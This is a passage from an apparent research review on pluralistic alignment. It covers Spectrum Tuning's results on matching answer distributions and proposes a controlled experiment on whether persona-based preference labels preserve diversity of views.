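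The method starts with a base model and trains it to predict the answers, without labelling any as preferred or rejected. As in pretraining, the loss is lowest when the probability the model gives each answer matches its true frequency, so training doesn't reward exaggerating the majority. For the first answer in an example, the model has only the description, so it should spread its probability over all plausible answers. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones to infer which person or source they come from.

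Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on three model families, with data sources that were not used in training. The table gives averages across the families. The first column shows the distance from the correct distribution of answers (0 is a perfect match), mostly on questions that people had answered. The second shows how many different valid answers a model gave in 100 attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check.

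| Model | Distance from correct distribution | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |

The base models gave varied answers but often failed to follow the task description, while the instruction-tuned models followed it but repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning largely avoided both problems, but it matched distributions significantly better than the base models in only 10 of 21 comparisons, with no clear difference in 10 and a worse result in one.

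The varied data contributed to these results. Sorensen and colleagues also trained models on data consisting mainly of questions with one correct answer. These models had an average distance of 0.111 and gave 12.7 different valid answers, compared with 0.086 and 21.8 for models trained on the same amount of varied data.

Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a finished assistant. Its models did worse than instruction-tuned ones on general tests and often ignored requirements such as answering in five words. Each user would also see only one opinion on the fuel tax, though the opinion would vary between users.

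A developer could use answers written by personas as training data, but the model would then reproduce any flattening in them.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains one model on pooled persona labels and another on labels from an unconditioned judge, then compares the range of views in the two models' responses. The experiments that keep groups separate don't make this comparison either. Li and colleagues come closest, but their experiment has no version without personas and doesn't measure coverage. Whether pooled persona labels benefit a user who states no identity is therefore untested.

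A fair test would use the same judge, prompts and candidate responses for both models, with only the persona added or removed. The candidates would need to express different views, and some would need to present several views in one answer. Researchers would measure coverage and validity in single answers, and separately measure how much the answers vary when they repeat a question. PLURAL lost national variation even with a separate model for each country, which is a reason to measure variety in the trained model instead of assuming that it carries over from the labels.

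The test would also need a third model, trained on the unconditioned judge's labels with some reversed at random. When personas disagree about a pair, their labels partly cancel out, so training moves the model less far from its starting point. If the starting model gives varied answers, this alone could preserve some of the variety. Random reversals would have a similar effect without reflecting anyone's views, so the researchers should reverse enough labels to match the personas' rate of disagreement. If the persona-trained model had no better coverage or validity than this third model, the personas would have added nothing beyond the effect of random noise.
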